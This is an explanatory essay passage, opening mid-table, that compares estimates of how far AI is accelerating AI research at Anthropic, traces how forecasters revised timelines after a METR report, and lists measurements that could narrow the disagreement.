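| Let AI make methods improve 2.45 times as fast (the middle of Cotra's range) instead of 2.05 | 6.0 | 1.4 times |
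| Add Cotra's allowance for ideas becoming harder to find | 10 | 1.7 times |

Several assumptions contribute to the gap. The largest contribution, a little over a third on a logarithmic scale, comes from the allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Observers disagree about how to model this effect, and the size of the allowance depends on how long AI has been the main cause of the faster pace. If AI became the main cause only shortly before October, Anthropic has used up fewer easy ideas and the allowance should be smaller.

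The first step matters nearly as much, and it is a question of fact. For the speedup to have risen from 1.55 in April to 10 in November, the excess over 1 must have doubled about every 1.7 months. Even the speedups that staff reported grew more slowly, from about 4 in April to about 12 in the autumn, which means the excess doubled every three to four months. At that rate, 1.55 becomes about 3, close to the 3.7 derived from the AI Futures Project's figure. Greenblatt's April estimate is therefore compatible with the lower reading of METR's report but hard to reconcile with Cotra's.

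Kwa's estimate reaches 5.3 to 7.1 by November, within a factor of two of Cotra's, so someone who starts from it has a smaller gap to explain. But his estimate depends on how much of Anthropic's additional code is useful. Under the less favourable assumptions about code that Rush suggested, his second-quarter figure would fall to about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's.

### How observers changed their views

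In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, and the following spring it moved them to earlier ones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the group judged that progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario.

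METR's report then surprised the group. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose model-based forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues now put AI's effect five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They have looked for the mistake in their model but have not reached a firm conclusion.

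People who judge AI by easily checked programming tasks will tend to give higher speedups than people who judge it by ordinary company work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's test set when checking the results is easy and takes few resources. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. On typical tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the manageable length is two to three times shorter than on METR's tests.

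In April, he had already written in his Redwood Research post that if he came to believe the true serial speedup was 4, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, who had expected more. AI companies had been describing rapid internal progress for some time. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. But Mowshowitz also worries that some are overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

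These revisions should not count as separate confirmations of a large speedup, because most of them respond to METR's report, and the evidence METR found most informative is still secret. The estimates are also not fully independent. Greenblatt helped with Cotra's modelling, and Kokotajlo took Greenblatt's private figure into account when he settled on 2. The conversions of Amodei's and the AI Futures Project's figures both use Greenblatt's weights, so a mistake in those weights would shift both in the same direction.

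### Why the same evidence can support opposite views

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

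Toner and colleagues describe four ways AI could affect the pace of research. In the first, AI multiplies researchers' productivity by increasing amounts, and the gains build on one another. In the second, AI also takes over a growing share of the work, but each improvement yields too little to keep the process going. In the third, the tasks AI cannot do limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. In the fourth, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even if research moves very fast.

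All four are compatible with a labour speedup of 2 or 3 today, so new data may not settle the argument. At the time of the workshop, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. One side could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, and the other as a software problem that would soon be fixed. When AI automates more tasks, one side expects this to speed up the next round of automation. The other replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so the next ones will be harder.

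METR's report is consistent with progress either compounding or levelling off. METR found a sustained doubling of the pace on well-specified tasks, which looks like the start of compounding progress. But it also warned that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks, which is where someone who predicts a plateau would expect progress to stall.

The workshop's argument applies more to the future than to the present, because whether progress will level off depends on obstacles nobody has reached yet. This month's labour speedup depends on work people are already doing. Greenblatt considers a large disagreement about the current speedup especially tractable, though he admits that better measurements will be hard to get. The November revisions support his view, since many forecasters changed their numbers substantially in response to a single report, even though most of them already took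 rapid automation seriously.

### Measurements that would narrow the gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects on safety and oversight. They recommend using several together because no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Toner and colleagues propose a similar set, including signs that only the companies can observe. Some of these metrics bear directly on the assumptions that make the estimates differ.

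| Assumption in dispute | Useful measurement | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| How large the speedup was in spring 2026 | Records of how researchers spend their time, staff surveys and trials that compare people with and without AI | Chan and colleagues |
| How much faster methods are improving | The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in training, measured regularly | Toner and colleagues |
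| How much of the gain comes from compute | How companies divide their compute between uses, and how much they spend on it relative to staff | Both |
| Whether AI helps outside engineering | The size and difficulty of the tasks researchers delegate, and any new kinds of work people take on | Toner and colleagues |

Regular measurements of methods would help most with Cotra's figure, because they would replace her guess that methods are improving two to three times as fast. If companies also published staff numbers and experiment compute for the same months, outsiders could estimate how much more labour each improvement now takes. That estimate would test the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is the largest step in the comparison with Greenblatt.

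The workshop's fourth picture gains support if researchers keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do as they hand over old ones, while the first becomes more likely if they run out of such tasks. Toner and colleagues also suggest comparing how much compute a company gives to human-designed and AI-designed experiments, which would show how far it trusts AI's judgement about what to try.

Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track headcount and how they divide compute and spending. Time records would take more work, but outside organisations could help by writing time-tracking software and designing surveys. Outsiders can already make rough estimates of headcount and compute from public sources.

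Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost for some of these measurements. Anthropic already has estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR saw but could not publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their compute, and perhaps release only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could not show whether Anthropic's speedup is closer to 3 or to 10. Outside auditors with access to each company's figures could answer that question if they were free to publish the result.
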